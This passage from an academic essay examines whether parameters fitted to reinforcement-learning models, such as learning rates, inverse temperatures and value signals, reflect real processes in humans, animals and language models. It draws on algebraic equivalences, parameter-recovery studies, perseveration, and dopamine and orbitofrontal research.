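The scores depend heavily on language models, which also extracted the passages. One expert supplied all 251 reference labels used to develop and check the instructions, so nobody knows how closely two experts would have agreed. The language models agreed well overall but poorly on passages in the middle of the scale, where the wording is most ambiguous. One passage contains the claim that neurons "must represent probability distributions". GPT-5.1 scored it 85, Gemini 81 and Claude 36. Colombo and Seriès use the same sentence fragment, with the same internal quotation marks,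 to report a claim by Ma and colleagues that they then treat with caution. If their article is the source, GPT-5.1 and Gemini scored the passage as though Colombo and Seriès held the view they were reporting.

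## Why different algorithms can produce the same fit

Rescorla answered instrumentalists about perception by pointing out that nobody had worked out a detailed rival to the Bayesian models. But anyone who knows school algebra can write down a detailed rival to a simple learning model. Some rivals make the same predictions as the Rescorla-Wagner model after every possible history of rewards, so nobody could distinguish them from it using records of choices. Others occasionally make slightly different predictions, but the differences may be too small to detect by fitting the models to a hundred choices.

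### The learning rule as a weighted sum

Rearranged, the Rescorla-Wagner rule makes the new value a blend of the old value and the latest reward, weighted by the learning rate $\alpha$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,r$$

The old value is itself a blend of an earlier value and an earlier reward, so we can substitute one into the other until only rewards and the starting value $V_0$ remain. After three rewards,

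$$V_3 = \alpha\,r_3 + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,r_2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2\,r_1 + (1-\alpha)^3\,V_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.3, the rewards have the weights from the earlier example, 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147, and the sum for the rewards 1, 0 and 1 is again 0.6185. For any number of rewards $n$,

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n\,V_0 + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-\alpha)^{n-j}\,r_j$$

The step-by-step calculation passed through the values 0.65 and 0.455 and computed three prediction errors. None of these numbers appears in the sum. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) used this formula to fit the model to people's choices. They could calculate the probability of each choice about 200 times faster than running a simulated learner through the experiment. Their computer could fit the model without carrying out the learning process the model describes.

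A language model could take the same shortcut. Most language models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. Attention scores each earlier piece of the prompt, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those pieces in proportion to their weights. The conversion uses the softmax rule, so equal differences in score produce equal ratios between weights. If the score drops by 0.357 for each reward further back, each reward gets 0.7 times the weight of the one after it, because $e^{-0.357}$ is 0.7. A fixed entry for the starting value can take the remaining weight. In principle, the network could then compute 0.6185 from the list of past plays in a single operation, without keeping a running value or calculating a prediction error.

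This mechanism is possible, but the algebra is not evidence that any particular model uses it. The match also requires the weights to fall with each play of the same machine, because in the plain Rescorla-Wagner model a machine's value stays the same while the participant plays the other one. If the weights fell with each line of the prompt instead, and two successive plays of machine A were five lines apart, the older reward would have 17% of the newer one's weight instead of 70%. An experiment could detect that difference. But if the weights match exactly, the two algorithms compute the same function from rewards to choices, and only evidence from inside the system could distinguish them.

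### A Bayesian learner that corrects its errors

Suppose that a learner begins with a uniform prior, which treats every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After $n$ plays with $s$ wins, the learner's average estimate of the probability is

$$m_n = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The next play brings a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, which adds $r$ to the wins and 1 to the plays:

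$$m_{n+1} = \frac{s+r+1}{n+3} = \frac{(n+2)\,m_n + r}{n+3} = m_n + \frac{1}{n+3}\,(r - m_n)$$

The result is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate that falls from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 and so on.

| Play | Reward | Bayesian learning rate | Bayesian estimate | Value with a constant rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.6 | 0.6185 |

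A system could produce 0.667, 0.5 and 0.6 by applying Bayes' rule to a whole distribution, by correcting errors at a falling rate, or by counting wins and dividing (2/3, 2/4, 3/5). These three procedures always give the same values.

The constant-rate learner differs from them because its value depends on the order of the rewards. The Bayesian estimate after two wins and a loss is 0.6 in any order, because it weights every reward equally. With a constant rate of 0.3, the value is 0.5285 if the loss comes last, 0.6185 if it comes second and 0.6815 if it comes first.

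Ostwald and colleagues compared how well a Bayesian learner and a learner with a constant learning rate fitted the choices of 60 people. In each of ten blocks, a participant chose 30 times between two buttons whose chances of reward added up to 1, so a loss on one button was as informative as a win on the other. The Bayesian learner fitted 44 participants best and the constant-rate learner 16, after a penalty for the constant-rate model's extra parameter, the learning rate. Ostwald and colleagues also proved that a learner with a falling rate makes the same decisions as the Bayesian learner after every history, so they did not fit it separately. Their result is therefore evidence that most of these people gave old and new outcomes similar weight, but not that they held a probability distribution in mind, even though the name "Bayesian" suggests it.

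When simulated with its fitted parameters, even the winning model chose the better button more often than people did in the first trials and less often after the tenth.

The equivalence also weakens the objection that Bayesian calculations are too complex for a brain. Ostwald and colleagues point out that in this task the calculation needs only a running estimate and a count of the trials. These two numbers determine the learner's entire posterior distribution. Whether a system that stores only them "represents a distribution" depends partly on what that phrase means.

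### A constant fitted to a changing rate

A researcher who fits the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner model to the Bayesian learner's choices will still get a single learning rate, a compromise between the rates the learner used. The fitted rate therefore depends on the length of the experiment. The Bayesian learner's rates average 0.16 over the first ten plays of a machine and 0.037 over the first hundred, so the same learner would probably seem to learn faster in a short experiment than in a long one. A fitted rate near 0.16 would describe how strongly recent rewards outweighed older ones over those ten plays, although the learner used a rate close to it only around the fourth and fifth.

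The compromise need not be close to the average either. The simulated learners that Nassar and Gold studied raised their learning rates after surprisingly large errors, which mostly happened when the task changed without warning. More adaptive learners had lower typical rates because changes were rare, but the constant rates fitted to them were higher. Nassar and Gold think that short bursts of fast learning influence the fit more than long periods of slow learning. The fitted inverse temperatures were also too low, since choices that the constant-rate model could not explain counted as noise. They were again too low when Nassar and Gold fitted a fully adaptive model to learners with constant rates.

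A learner with a constant learning rate and noisy choices could get about the same BIC as one with a highly adaptive learning rate and more consistent choices. However, the estimates were sound only for the constant-rate learner.

Nassar and Gold recommend tasks that measure the learning rate more directly. In one of their tasks, participants predict the next in a series of numbers. Someone who predicts 50, sees 60 and then predicts 53 has moved 3 of the 10 points towards the new number. Their learning rate on that trial is therefore 0.3, which can be calculated without fitting a model. In simulations of this task, the constant-rate model visibly failed just after a change. In a task that only involved choosing between four options, the estimates were also badly biased, but the failure was much harder to see. Stated predictions are still behaviour, so they can show that the rate changes but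 not how the participant arrives at each prediction.

### Noise and the scale of value

The choice rule multiplies the difference between two values by the inverse temperature $\beta$. Suppose that a participant feels each reward as $\gamma$ times its official size. If the starting values are on the same scale, every value in the model is then multiplied by $\gamma$, and the probability of choosing A becomes

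$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\gamma(V_A - V_B)}}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values on the official scale. Only the product $\beta\gamma$ affects the choices. In the earlier example, an inverse temperature of 5 and a difference of 0.1185 gave an exponent of 0.5925. A scale of 2 doubles the difference to 0.237, and an inverse temperature of 2.5 then gives the same exponent.

If one participant has a fitted inverse temperature ($\beta$) of 5 and another 2.5, the second may choose more erratically or may care half as much about the money (a lower $\gamma$). van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, discuss this problem in studies that correlate fitted parameters with brain activity or personality. Anything that correlates with $\beta$ when the researcher assumes $\gamma$ is 1 would correlate with $\gamma$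 if the researcher fixed $\beta$ instead. (They combine $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as a ratio, but their own learning rule implies the product.) They suggest stating parameters with their units, as people do with fuel consumption. Units also help when comparing studies. For example, the casino machines in Schubert and colleagues' prompts paid half a dollar, and entering a win as 0.5 instead of 1 would double the fitted inverse temperature without changing any choices.

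The learning rate doesn't have this problem, because the same $\alpha$ fits on any scale. When data are scarce, it does trade off with the inverse temperature, though less exactly. After one win on A, the values differ by $\alpha$ × 0.5, so the probability of choosing A next depends only on $\alpha$ times $\beta$. That probability is 68% both for a learning rate of 0.3 with an inverse temperature of 5 and for a rate of 0.15 with an inverse temperature of 10. If the learner chooses A again and gets nothing, the probabilities of choosing it a third time are 44% and 47%. More choices will eventually distinguish these two learners, though they can't separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$.

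### Repeating a choice or learning more from wins

When researchers fit separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes to people's choices, the rate for good outcomes is often higher. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) also studied tasks that show what the rejected option would have paid. They concluded that people learn more from outcomes that confirm their choice, meaning good outcomes for the chosen option and bad outcomes for the rejected one.

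In 2018 Kentaro Katahira warned that a habit of repeating choices could produce a higher estimated learning rate for good outcomes than for bad ones. Suppose options A and B both start at a value of 0.5, and someone plays A twice, getting a win (1) and then a loss (0). With a learning rate of 0.5 for good outcomes and 0.2 for bad ones, A's value rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.6. With an inverse temperature of 5, the chance of choosing A again is 62%. With a single rate of 0.3, A's value ends at 0.455 and the chance is only 44%. But a person with that single rate who tends to repeat choices might still choose A 62% of the time. If the fitted model doesn't include a tendency to repeat, a low learning rate for losses is the easiest way to fit those choices.

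The remedy is to give repetition a term of its own. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, add a "choice trace" $C$ for each option. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards 1, and that of the other option moves the same fraction of the way towards 0, whatever the outcome was. The choice rule becomes

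$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(V_A - V_B)\, -\, \varphi(C_A - C_B)}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the strength of the habit. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and the traces start at 0, two choices of A raise its trace to 0.75. A habit strength of 0.97 then brings the single-rate learner's chance of choosing A from 44% to 62%.

Sugawara and Katahira simulated learners with equal learning rates for good and bad outcomes and a habit of repeating choices. When they fitted a model with two learning rates but no choice trace to represent the habit, the estimated rate was higher for good outcomes. They also simulated learners with unequal rates and no habit, and fitting a model with a choice trace but only one learning rate wrongly indicated a repetition habit. Fitting a hybrid model with two learning rates and a choice trace recovered the correct pattern in both cases.

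They then applied the hybrid to people. In their own online experiment, with 143 participants in each version of the task, the bias towards good outcomes was clear when the model had no trace. It shrank but remained with a trace that covered only the latest choice, and disappeared with one that faded gradually over several choices. Palminteri and colleagues had tested a repetition term, but only for the latest choice. In a reanalysis of their data, the bias vanished when participants saw only the outcome of their own choice, and shrank greatly when they saw both outcomes. In a third data set, which Yael Niv and colleagues published in 2012, people learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, and adding the trace made no difference.

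*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* pooled several experiments and found that adding a gradual trace of past choices to the model significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias but did not remove it. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, accordingly treat both confirmation bias and perseveration as detectable in people. However, *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* reports that even models with a repetition term can show asymmetric learning when fitted to simulated learners that merely repeat their choices. I think it is safest to conclude that repetition explains much of the apparent asymmetry, though how much is left remains uncertain.

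Katahira also proposed a test that does not require fitting a learning model. If the learning rates differ, the effect of an earlier outcome on the next choice should depend on the outcome that followed. An example is two plays of A from a starting value of 0.5.

| Learning rates | Effect of a first win instead of a loss, if the second play wins | The same, if the second play loses |
|---|---|---|
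| 0.5 for good outcomes, 0.2 for bad | 0.175 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 for both | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A habit adds the same amount to A's appeal in every case, so it cannot create the difference in the top row. Sugawara and Katahira found no sign of such a difference in their online experiment. This agrees with the hybrid model, although *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* warns that such behavioural markers can also mislead.

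Changing the task can help distinguish some of the competing explanations. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* describes four experiments that mixed free choices with forced ones. The bias in learning rates appeared only for free choices, which counts against a general tendency to learn more from good news. But this result doesn't separate confirmation bias from repetition, because a habit of repeating one's own choices would also affect only free choices. Repetition is an obvious alternative explanation for the asymmetric learning rates that researchers have reported for language models, since each past choice is printed in the prompt and the model could copy it.

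### What parameter recovery tests

Parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate a model with known parameters and try to get them back, tests whether the fitting procedure would find roughly the right numbers if the participant ran this model. It provides no evidence that the participant does run it. A system that computes the weighted sum directly makes the same choices as the step-by-step learner, so the procedure would recover the 0.3 equally well from either.

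Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario", since the mind is almost certainly more complicated than the model. In one of their examples, simulated participants slightly prefer the left-hand machine. When they fitted a model without this preference, the estimates of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature were much less accurate. Adding the preference to the model largely restored their accuracy. Ordinary recovery with the simpler model would not have revealed the problem, because its simulated participants have no preference for either side.

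A failed parameter recovery can show that different algorithms make the same choices. Ostwald and colleagues could recover learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 if choices were not too noisy, but when the true rate was above 0.5, the estimates hardly changed with it. This is because the learner in their model picks whichever button has an estimated chance of reward above one half, apart from occasional slips. If the learning rate exceeds 0.5, the latest outcome always outweighs everything before it, so the learner stays after each win and switches after each loss, whether the rate is 0.6 or 0.9. Someone who followed the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" without estimating any values would make the same choices. One participant's fitted rate was 0.67, but a rate in that range indicates little more than that the latest outcome decided the next choice.

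A researcher knows which model won a comparison and wants to know what produced the data. Wilson and Collins therefore also calculated how often the winner among their five simulated models had produced the data. When choices were noisy, the figure was 97% for wins by the most complex model but only 54% for wins by a model of random responding. Both percentages assume that one of the five models produced the data, and nobody knows whether that is true for a person or a language model.

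### Fits to algorithms outside the model class

Computer algorithms offer a way to drop that assumption, because we can read their code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted a model of human choice to three standard bandit algorithms, none of which works the way the model does. The model estimates the value $Q$ of each machine and its own uncertainty $S$ about that value. The probability of choosing machine $k$ is proportional to

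$$e^{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho I_k\,]}$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if machine $k$ was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ indicates random exploration, or unpredictable choice. A positive $\phi$ indicates directed exploration, a preference for machines that the participant knows little about, and a positive $\rho$ indicates repetition. In a recovery test based on human estimates, the procedure worked well. For example, it returned an average $\phi$ of 0.87 when the true average was 0.88.

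The first algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each machine's average reward and always picks the machine with the highest total. The bonus is larger for machines it has tried less often. If rewards have a standard deviation of about 3.2, then by the tenth play a machine tried once gets a bonus of about 8.9 and a machine tried eight times gets about 3.2. Thompson sampling draws a random guess for each machine from a posterior distribution and picks the machine with the highest guess. The epsilon-greedy algorithm picks a machine at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the one with the best average so far.

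In a task with two machines and steady payouts, UCB's directed exploration showed up in the fit as a $\phi$ of 1.40. The 45 people who had done the same task had a $\phi$ of 1.08, so a simple formula and a human brain can produce similar estimates. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy had a much lower $\beta$ than UCB, as expected from their random steps. All three algorithms had a positive $\rho$ on average, although none of them takes its previous choice into account. They repeat choices because the same machine usually stays ahead until new rewards change the estimates.

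Zhang and colleagues also varied the probability of a random choice in epsilon-greedy from 0 to 0.9. Here are three of the ten settings, with the product of $\beta$ and $\phi$ added.

| $\epsilon$ | $\beta$ | $\phi$ | $\beta$ × $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.1 | 0.32 |

The estimate of $\beta$ fell across all ten settings as choices became more random, so it tracked a real tendency even though the algorithm contains no softmax rule. The estimate of $\phi$ was much less reliable. Epsilon-greedy doesn't use uncertainty, yet the estimate implied a strong aversion to uncertain machines at one setting and a huge preference for them at another. The scaling problem explains part of this. The model multiplies $\phi$ by $\beta$, so when $\beta$ is close to zero, even a weak effect requires an enormous $\phi$. The product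 $\beta\phi$ varies far less, but it still changes sign.

When Zhang and colleagues increased UCB's bonus, $\phi$ stayed positive but $\beta$ fell steadily, so some of the additional directed exploration appeared as randomness in the fit. In a second task, with four machines whose payouts drifted over time, UCB's $\phi$ was about −10, even though the bonus was still in its code. This is probably because the fitted model's uncertainty about a drifting machine grows the longer nobody plays it, while UCB's bonus is designed for steady payouts and grows very slowly. UCB therefore neglected the machines with the highest uncertainty in the model.

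Zhang and colleagues treat the parameters as a projection of behaviour onto a space that researchers can interpret, "not as an assumption of cognitive equivalence". Their results support this reading. UCB's estimate of 1.40 correctly describes its tendency to try the less familiar of two steady machines. But anyone who read $\phi$ as a measure of a step in the algorithm would wrongly conclude from the second task that UCB penalises uncertainty, and from the table that epsilon-greedy sometimes rewards it. The tendency also depends on the kind of task. The estimate from two steady machines would have given the wrong prediction for four drifting ones, even though the algorithm was the same.

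## Whether fitted learning parameters are real in humans and animals

Zhang and colleagues could compare their estimates with the algorithms' code. Nobody can do that with a person, but researchers can fit a model to the same person in several tasks and check whether the parameter estimates agree. They can also record brain activity and look for the model's quantities in the recordings. Researchers have used both tests on people and animals for much longer than on language models.

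### The same people in three tasks

If a learning rate is a property of a person, someone who learns fast in one task should also learn fast in another. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who did three learning tasks in one session. The last two columns give the average fitted learning rates.

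| Task | What participants had to learn | Feedback | Rate for good outcomes | Rate for bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | Which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers | Right answers win 70% of the time, wrong ones 30% | 0.22 | Fixed at 0 |
| Boxes | Which of two boxes holds a coin, when the correct box sometimes switches | The correct box pays 75% of the time, the other never | 0.77 | 0.62 |
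| Buttons | Which of three buttons goes with each of two to five pictures | Always accurate | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The average learning rate for good outcomes was eleven times as high with the boxes as with the buttons, and rates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Part of the difference between tasks may come from the models, because the researchers used the best-fitting model for each task. The model for the buttons had a separate memory component, so its learning rates reflect only what that component doesn't explain.

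The disposition claim is compatible with different averages across tasks, because the fastest learner in one task could still be the fastest in the others. Eckstein and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in another, after accounting for age. Zero means no relation, and a dash means the parameter was missing or fixed in one of the models.

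| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of choice | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, good outcomes | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate, bad outcomes | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Only the first two numbers in each of the top two rows are statistically significant. People who chose erratically with the butterflies tended to do so in the other tasks too, and the learning rate for good outcomes carried over to a similar extent. The learning rate for bad outcomes did not carry over, and its relation with age reversed between tasks. It was lowest at about 13 to 15 with the boxes but rose into early adulthood with the buttons, so a psychologist who had used only one of these two tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

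Noisy estimates could also produce weak relations like these. To check, the researchers simulated learners that kept the same parameters in all three tasks and estimated those parameters in the same way. The estimates agreed between every pair of tasks. People's estimates agreed significantly less than the simulated learners' in most comparisons, so noise in the fitting can't explain the whole difference.

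They also asked whether each parameter measures a single process. If it does, the best predictor of a learning rate in one task should be the same learning rate in another. But the learning rate for good outcomes in the butterfly task was related to every parameter from the box task except the learning rate for good outcomes, and also to memory parameters from the button task. Nothing from the other tasks predicted the box task's learning rate for good outcomes.

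Eckstein and colleagues explain these results by what each task demands. With the buttons, "incorrect" always means that the choice was wrong, so people do better if they react strongly to it. With the boxes, a missing coin may be bad luck, and people who stayed after a loss did better. In both tasks, the fitted rate for bad outcomes tracked how often people stayed after a loss, but that behaviour changed with the task. The researchers conclude that we cannot measure an individual's "intrinsic learning rate".

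This is evidence against the disposition claim for learning rates, and weaker evidence against it for randomness of choice. The update claim could still be true, since a brain could adjust its learning rate to the task.

### Memory that can pass for fast learning

Anne Collins and Michael Frank published the button task in 2012 to separate slow learning from working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind for a short time. Someone who learns slowly from rewards should improve at the same pace per picture whether there are two pictures or six. Working memory can handle two pictures easily but not six. People learned much faster with fewer pictures, so Collins and Frank combined the two processes in one model. Its memory component has a learning rate of 1, so it stores the latest outcome exactly but soon loses it.

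A simplified example shows how a fitted learning rate can include the effect of memory. Suppose slow learning has a rate of 0.1 and a button starts at a value of 0.5. After one win, the slow value is 0.55, while memory holds the outcome, 1. If the two count equally, the blend is 0.775, which is what a single learning rule with a rate of 0.55 would give. With six pictures, memory might count for only a tenth. The blend is then 0.595, and the apparent learning rate falls to 0.19, although the slow process still has a rate of 0.1.

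The mistake matters most when researchers compare groups of people. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* reports that faster forgetting can look like a learning deficit.

Later work raises doubts about the slow process as well. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants. Six used the version of the task with accurate feedback, in which every picture has one right button and two wrong ones. A learner that uses prediction errors lowers the value of a wrong button each time it fails, so when it makes a mistake, it should usually pick the wrong button it has tried less often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that condition. In two data sets, when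 there were many pictures, people's late mistakes mostly repeated the wrong choice they had made more often before.

Models that combined memory with learning from prediction errors could not reproduce this pattern. The best model had a slow component that treats every choice as if it had been rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.1, a prediction-error learner would lower a button's value from 0.5 to 0.45 after a failure, but this component raises the button's strength from 0.5 to 0.55. The component is a habit and would never find the right buttons by itself. It works because memory steers early choices towards them, and the habit then strengthens whatever the person keeps choosing.

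Collins also simulated this combination on two slot machines. The habit component alone chose at chance. With a large enough contribution from memory, it developed preferences much like those of a reward learner, so a researcher using an ordinary bandit task could easily mistake one for the other. Collins does not rule out that another prediction-error model could explain the mistakes, or that a small contribution from prediction errors went undetected.

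In a larger bandit study, the weakness was again in the update rule. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 862 people who chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points, with payouts that drifted over time. They fitted models to some participants and used them to predict the choices of others.

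| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Best of many standard learning models | 60.6% |
| The same structure, with any update rule from old value and reward to new value | 60.8% |
| As above, but the update can also use the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| A separate, richer memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| General neural network | 68.3% |

Replacing the usual equation with a more flexible one barely helped, which suggests that the limitation was keeping only one number per option. The model with richer memory predicted as well as the general network. It doesn't use an option's old value to calculate the new one, so it has no ordinary prediction error.

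One pattern in people's choices shows why running averages failed. Suppose someone picks the same option twice and gets 60 points the second time. The running average is higher if the first reward was 80 than if it was 40, so the standard model predicts that people are more likely to pick the option again after 80. But they were more likely to pick it again after 40, when the reward had risen.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports a similar result for a task of this kind. A program found by AI seemed to correct the chosen option's value step by step, but the researchers discovered that they could simplify the rule to replacing the old value with the latest reward. The values of the unchosen options still changed gradually.

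These are serious objections to the update claim, at least for such tasks. But a richer model that predicts better is still only fitted to behaviour, and the same doubts about rival algorithms apply to it. Collins also accepts that the brain may compute prediction errors that have little influence on choices in many experiments. The main evidence that the brain computes them comes from recordings of dopamine neurons.

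### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons deep in the brain release widely. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings of these neurons in monkeys with temporal-difference learning, which extends the Rescorla-Wagner model by updating predictions from moment to moment within a trial. An unexpected drop of juice caused a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the burst came at the signal and the juice caused none. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal level at the moment the juice was due.

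A prediction error behaves in the same way. With a reward of 1, the error is 1 when the animal expects nothing and 0 when it expects the full reward. If it expects 1 and gets nothing, the error is −1. The drop in firing when an expected reward is missing is especially good evidence, because no external event at that moment causes it. The firing supports realism much more strongly than a good fit to choices does, since researchers can record the signal the theory describes separately. But it does not show that a learning rate of 0.3 fitted to someone's choices is the fraction by which the brain multiplies the error.

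In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in rats rather than only recording from them. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, because there is no prediction error. When the researchers activated the neurons as the expected reward arrived, the rats did learn about the new cue.

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back for the cause when something important happens, rather than by predicting rewards and correcting the predictions. In their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine signals these causal associations.

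Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and a drop of juice follows 50 of them, while another 150 drops arrive without a tone. Half of the tones lead to juice, but only 50 of the 200 drops, or 25%, come after a tone. An animal that has learned the 25% figure and knows how common tones and drops are can use Bayes' rule to work out how often a tone leads to juice (0.25 × 200 / 100 = 0.5). It could therefore predict rewards well without having learned by correcting its predictions.

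The two accounts make the same predictions for many classic results, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where the predictions differ. In one test, they gave mice drops of sugar water at unpredictable times. A prediction error should be large from the start and not grow, but the dopamine response grew with experience.

Defenders of prediction errors have replied with their own tests. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* discusses work by Qian and colleagues, who gave animals extra rewards that weakened the link between a cue and its reward. In some cases a different cue announced the extra rewards, and in others nothing did. If animals only look back from rewards to the original cue, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the link equally. The unannounced ones weakened it more. This would be expected if animals look forward from cues to rewards, because unannounced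 rewards make reward likely even without the cue.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* answers that animals may treat the two cues as partly the same. Every announced reward would then still follow "a cue", which would protect the original association. This could be right, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports further evidence for ANCCR. Dopamine responses to a cue emerged after about 25 trials in which the reward was omitted, but dips at the missing reward appeared only after about 107. Under standard temporal-difference models, the two should develop together or the dips should come first. According to the paper, a modified model in which animals learn the timing of a reward later than its connection with the cue might also explain the delay. The paper also reports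 that the speed of learning depends on the time between rewards, which is another reason not to treat a learning rate as a fixed property of an animal.

Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) offer another alternative besides ANCCR. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, they argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives an animal about when a reward will come.

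All of these accounts are realist. Both sides in the dispute over ANCCR think that dopamine carries a quantity the brain uses for learning, but they disagree about which one. Brain recordings have not removed underdetermination, but they have made possible many more tests that the rival accounts could fail.

### "As if" and "because"

Even if prediction errors are real, that would not show that people choose by comparing the values of their options. Paul Glimcher, one of the founders of neuroeconomics, has made the strongest claim that they do. His *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2011) contrasts the "as if" models of traditional economics with "because" models, in which people choose an option because their brains compute a value for each option and select the highest.

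"As if" and "because" models can fail in different ways. In the theory of revealed preference, an "as if" model, only the order of the utilities matters. If value is a firing rate, it is measured in nerve impulses per second, and recordings could show that no neurons fire at such rates. That would refute the "because" model but not the "as if" model. Camerer's *A Review Essay about Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis by Paul Glimcher* praises the book for describing how economic, psychological and neural explanations can be linked.

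Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reply that the brain may usually choose without computing economic value. They use "economic value" to mean a number for each thing's worth on a single scale, so that apples, money and free time can all be compared. They accept that people can work out such values when they need to, but heuristics such as the priority heuristic explain many choices without them.

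Their main alternative is a policy learner, which adjusts its tendencies to act without estimating what each action is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A value learner would end up with estimates close to those numbers, while a policy learner might end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then always pick the third action, which is one of the best, but it would have no record that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

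A well-known version of this idea, the actor-critic model, also computes prediction errors. Its critic estimates how much reward the situation as a whole offers and compares that estimate with the reward received. Its actor makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. If the brain works like this, dopamine could carry a genuine prediction error even though nothing in the brain corresponds to the value of a particular slot machine.

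Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the one from the losing pair. That choice makes no sense if they had learned what each option was worth, but it does if they had learned a tendency to choose the better option in each pair. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that value models can explain some context effects by rescaling value to the range of options available.

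The brain evidence for economic value centres on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Many neurons there fire more for options that an animal prefers. But in an early study, the response to a reward was weak when the alternative was better and strong when it was worse. If the neurons encoded worth on a single scale, their response to the reward should have been the same both times. Attention, surprise and preparation for movement also vary with value, so any of them could produce the correlation between firing and preference.

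Hayden and Niv therefore suggest testing whether the signal is additive. If two pictures each predict 0.1 millilitres of juice, the response to the pair should resemble the response to a single picture that predicts 0.2. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test. Interventions have not settled the matter either. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, electrical stimulation of the region can bias choices, but studies that damaged or silenced it produced conflicting results.

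### Neurons that seem to track value

Researchers have often reported that neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine, represent the values of individual actions. They usually fit a Rescorla-Wagner model to an animal's choices, calculate the values of the two actions on every trial, and test whether a neuron's firing correlates with exactly one of them. Studies using this method have classified 10% to 40% of striatal neurons as "action-value neurons".

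Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that the method can detect action-value neurons in data that contain none. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, unrelated to any task, and paired them with action values from a simulated learner. The standard test classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did follow an action value.

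When recordings from real neurons were paired with the unrelated simulated values, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex also passed, as did 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

The error occurs because both series change slowly. An action's value might be low for the first half of a session and high for the second. A neuron that happens to fire faster as the session goes on will correlate with that value. The test treats each of the 170 or so trials as independent evidence, although the value may have changed substantially only a few times. Adding trials does not help, because a weaker correlation then counts as significant. Researchers could make the same mistake when they probe a language model's activations for value.

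Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions. A neuron that tracks value should correlate more strongly with the values its own animal was learning at the time. In simulations, this test reduced false detections to chance level, although it found only 29% of the true action-value neurons. When they applied it to earlier recordings from rats, it classified 3.6% of the neurons as action-value neurons, compared with 32% under the standard test.

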